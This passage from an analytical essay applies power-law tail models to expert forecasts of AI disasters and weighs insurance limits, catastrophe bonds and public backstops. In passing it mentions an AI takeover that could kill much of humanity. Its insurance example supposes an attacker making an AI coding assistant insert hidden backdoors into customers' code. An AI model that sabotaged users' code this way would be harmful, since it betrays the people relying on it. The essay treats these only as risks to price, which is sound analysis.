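| Experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 0.6 |

α falls as the horizon lengthens. If one power law described AI disasters at all times, a longer horizon would raise both probabilities by about the same factor and leave α almost unchanged. α may fall because forecasters expect systems able to cause extinction to arrive later than systems able to cause smaller disasters. Some of the fall may be noise, since few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in 100,000. The ratio of two medians can also differ from a typical forecaster's own ratio.

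The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), reports that the median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts also gave a 2% chance that AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity by then. Under a Poisson model, these probabilities correspond to 0.97 and 0.020 expected events, a ratio of about 48. A tenth of humanity is about 17 million times as many people as 50, so α = ln 48/ln(17 million) = 0.23. If we instead use the $100 billion threshold, which is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths at AIRO's exchange rate, α is 0.39.

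Both values are below the 0.53 that Clauset estimated for wars. They could mean that experts expect AI harms to have an extremely heavy tail. They could equally mean that experts imagine a takeover that kills much of humanity at once as a danger unrelated to accidents and cyberattacks.

### When extinction is a lump

An AI system that could overpower humanity might kill everyone without any intermediate disaster being likely. Extinction then has its own probability, which the power law for other disasters doesn't determine. The superforecasters' figures for 2100 show what this does to the exponent:

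| Assumption | α for the other disasters | Chance that AI kills at least 1% of humanity by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No separate lump | 0.75 | 11% |
| Lump of 0.3 percentage points at extinction | 1.4 | 35% |

Both rows match the two forecasts exactly. If the lump accounts for the entire 0.38%, the forecasts put no upper limit on α. An analyst who ignores a lump will therefore understate both α and the chance of smaller disasters.

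A forecast for a third size, such as 1% of humanity, could help to tell the two rows apart. The record of smaller disasters over time could also help, which supports Harford's hope for such forecasts. But even a record that gave α exactly would contain no information about the size of the lump. To estimate that size, a forecaster has to judge whether a takeover is possible and whether it would kill people.

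Because a disaster cannot kill more than all of humanity, forecasters can bound the average death toll without estimating a tail exponent. According to the superforecasters' medians for 2100, 18% of AI disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity cause extinction. If the other disasters kill only just over a tenth, the average death toll is about 26% of humanity. If they kill nearly everyone, it is close to 100%. The average is therefore uncertain by a factor of less than four, whatever the shape of the tail between these points.

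Forecasters disagree far more about how likely such disasters are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, about 170 times the 0.12% given by a sceptical group. Existential catastrophe, as the study uses the term, covers more than extinction, so these figures can't be combined with the earlier ones to calculate α.

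### Fitting a tail or stating bounds

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all, because they don't come from a validated method and because a policymaker who imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation, which a probability alone can't provide. The essay objects only to forecasts of existential risk and supports quantitative forecasts elsewhere. The tournament's track record doesn't answer this objection, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, all of them short-term.

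The reinsurer Gen Re makes a similar argument about insurance. It distinguishes risk, where an insurer can estimate a probability, from uncertainty, where it can't. In its example, an insurer sells 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million, for a total premium of $150 million a year. About 200 customers a year have an ordinary incident, which costs $250,000 on average, for a total of $50 million. The insurer can price these losses from past claims alone.

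Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and that an attacker has made it insert a hidden backdoor into their code. No insurer has a record of such an event. But the contracts still limit what it can cost:

| Contract | Most the event can cost | Share of annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| Full limit of $2 million per policy | $8 billion | 5,333% |
| Sub-limit of $100,000 for shared software faults | $400 million | 267% |
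| Same sub-limit, if all 10,000 customers are affected | $1 billion | 667% |

The first two rows depend on the insurer knowing which customers use the assistant, but the last row holds even if the insurer knows nothing about its customers' suppliers. Adding ordinary losses of 33% of premium to the loss in the second row brings the total to 300% of premium, the level at which many reinsurers of cyber policies cap their payments.

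These bounds are more reliable than any fitted tail, but they aren't enough to decide whether to sell the policies. After ordinary losses, $100 million of the premium is left. Ignoring expenses, the insurer breaks even if the $400 million event has a 25% chance of happening each year, or if the $8 billion event has a 1.25% chance. It must still judge whether the true probability is below those levels. Tetlock's reply to Taleb has force here, because selling the policies implies a belief about the probability even if nobody writes it down. But this judgment is much easier than fitting a tail, since it needs only one comparison.

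A fitted tail is useful when no contract limits the loss, or when a decision-maker has to compare protection against losses of different sizes. Fitting one also requires the analyst to state assumptions that others can check. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an evaluation framework that includes a simpler calculation of expected loss, which multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that it causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. The framework also requires analysts to disclose heavy tails and shared causes, but nobody has validated it. If α is at or below 1 and there is no cap, the average severity is infinite, so even precise estimates of the two probabilities wouldn't give a usable answer.

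A reasonable compromise is to state the bound first, then the break-even probability, and then the range of probabilities from several tail models. If every plausible model gives a probability on the same side of break-even, the choice of model doesn't affect the decision. If some give probabilities above it and others below, the decision depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data, and a lower limit may be better than a more elaborate model.

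### Insurance limits, catastrophe bonds and public backstops

The expected cost of covering losses between two amounts is the area under S(x) between them. In the three-model example, the expected cost per event of each layer is:

| Losses covered | Pareto, α = 1 | Lognormal | Mixture of half-Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | $2.3 million | $1.6 million | $0.5 million |
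| $1 billion to $50 billion | $3.9 million | $0.4 million | effectively 0 |
| $50 billion to $100 trillion | $7.6 million | about $4,000 | effectively 0 |

For the lowest layer, the Pareto and lognormal costs differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so an insurer could charge for the higher cost and lose few customers if the lower one turned out to be right. For the highest layer, the two costs differ by a factor of more than 1,700, so an insurance limit protects the insurer against choosing the wrong tail as well as against large losses. But the limit doesn't make the losses smaller. In Gen Re's example, cutting the payout from $8 billion to $400 million leaves customers to bear up to $7.6 billion that the original policies would have covered.

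Catastrophe bonds can cover part of the middle layer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal by advocates of such bonds, describes how they could work for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral, and the AI developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the collateral pays for the damage, and the investors lose that money.

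The investors can't lose more than the collateral. If the bond pays out in full as soon as losses pass a threshold, its expected loss depends only on the probability of passing that threshold. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and a coupon of 10% to 14%. With 20 events a year and a threshold of $1 billion, the Pareto also gives an expected loss of about 2%, while the lognormal gives about 0.75%. Investors would roughly break even if the annual probability of a payout equaled the coupon, and both models put it well below that. If the bond instead paid in proportion to the loss, its expected loss would depend on the survival function across the whole layer it covers, but not beyond it.

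Five developers that each paid $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral at these prices. That is at most half of a billion-dollar loss and 1% of a $50 billion one. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would indicate that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. Investors could also decline to buy them because they dislike unknown probabilities, or because they don't want an asset that loses value just as their technology shares fall, a problem the proposal mentions.

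Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover almost nothing above about $50 billion, so a public backstop is the main way to compensate victims above that level. With 20 events a year, a government that promised to cover everything from there to $100 trillion would expect to pay about $150 million a year under the Pareto and less than $90,000 under the lognormal. With α = 0.5, the expected cost would also rise with the assumed cap. A government that charged developers a fee for this promise could not claim that the fee matched the risk.

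The government could cap its promise at, say, $500 billion. The cost under the Pareto distribution would then fall to $46 million a year, still more than 500 times the cost under the lognormal. It could also legally limit what operators owe and require them to insure up to that limit, as with nuclear power. Either rule limits what one party pays and leaves the rest of the loss to victims or a later emergency budget. To limit the loss itself, a government would have to act on its causes, for example by restricting how many hospitals, banks and power companies can depend on one provider's model. That would lower the maximum loss from one shared fault, and it wouldn't require an estimate of α.
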